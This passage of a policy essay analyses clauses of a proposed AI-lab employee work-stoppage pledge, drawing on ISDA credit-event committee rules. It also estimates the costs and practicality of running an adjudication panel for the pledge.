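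For clause 2, the drafters can rely on the ISDA rules, which let a firm ask about a credit event even if it is "not continuing" when the firm submits the request. Those rules also count a tied DC vote on a credit event as a "no" when the question goes to review. Clause 6 departs from them on ties because a lab could present a "no" from a divided pledge panel as proof of its innocence.

None of the three contract systems has an equivalent of clause 8. A swap pays the same amount whether or not the borrower later recovers, and a buyer who has validly left a merger doesn't have to come back. But a stoppage is partly meant to make the lab install S, and the lab may have done so by the time the panel rules.

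One option is to cancel the stoppage if S is complete. The lab could then start every model a month early without facing a stoppage, provided that it finished S before the panel answered. Another is to require the full three months, as the example pledge does. That is simple and a stronger deterrent, but once somebody has raised a question, the lab gains nothing by finishing S quickly. If the stoppage instead matches the gap, each day without S after the first 30 adds a day, up to three months.

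On the facts above, the panel would accept the question on 22 March and answer by 12 April, two days after the lab finished S. It would probably say "yes", unless the evaluator reported that S had been working all along. The lab could not use the emergency clause because it had told nobody within 48 hours. The signatories would stop for 40 days from 19 April. If three months' pay is $100,000, each would lose about $44,000, and the whole group would lose about $8.8 million instead of $20 million.

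A weakness of Clause 8 is that 30 days is a light response if a lab ran a very dangerous model without S for three days. Drafters who worry most about such cases should name the most important safeguards in the pledge and keep the full three months for those.

### Whether a small group could keep it running

The strongest objection is that a few dozen employees with demanding jobs cannot sustain all this. The rules of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees run to more than 130 pages, and their change log lists about 20 sets of amendments between 2009 and 2025. The governance committee that now oversees the rules has published agendas for six meetings since October 2025. According to ISDA (2026), S&P Global's work as administrator will include acting as secretary, building a new website and running the supporting infrastructure. Large banks and funds support this work because billions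 of dollars depend on it.

Nobody comparable backs a pledge. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* offers the simpler headcount version to anyone willing to take it up, as its author could not lead even that. The opening survey alone would probably need ethics approval, which would require a university or similar partner.

A rough budget shows how much depends on numbers. Suppose that each case costs $144,000: $96,000 for the three panel members, $36,000 for a lawyer to argue "no" and $12,000 for a technical adviser. Insurance and a lawyer to receive questions might cost another $54,000 a year. If *A* is the yearly cost, *C* the cost of a case, *r* the number of cases a year and *n* the number of signatories, each signatory pays

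(*A* + *rC*) / *n*

a year. With one case every three years, the total is $102,000 a year. That is $5,100 each for 20 signatories and $510 each for 200. If one in ten of the 1,200 or so lab employees whom Axios counted as signing *Pacing the Frontier* joined a pledge, each would pay $850. These costs are guesses, but they could double and 200 people could still afford them, since each is already risking $100,000 in pay.

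The lab could try to exhaust the fund by sending the panel thousands of pages. The 20-page limit in clause 6, which comes from the rules for external review, is a simple defence. But it does not limit the evidence, so the panel would also have to refuse anything not relevant to one of the three points or the emergency.

Keeping the procedure ready to use between cases is harder than paying for it. If three years pass without a question, the organisers may change jobs, a panel member may buy shares in a lab, and the evaluator's agreement with the lab may lapse. Nobody would notice these problems until they needed an answer.

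One standing panel could serve signatories at every lab, which would spread the cost and give the panel more questions to decide. It would need a permanent host, such as a university or an arbitration centre, to replace members and collect the fees. A host that takes money from a lab would raise the conflict-of-interest problem again, and no institution appears to have offered to host the panel.

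Twenty people at a single lab should not attempt the full version. They could name one retired judge in advance and set aside $1,600 each, for a total of $32,000, which would cover 40 hours at $800 an hour. One judge would be somewhat less accurate than a panel of three, and no one could take over if the judge fell ill. For a group that size, a single judge is probably still better than a panel that is written into the pledge but never set up.
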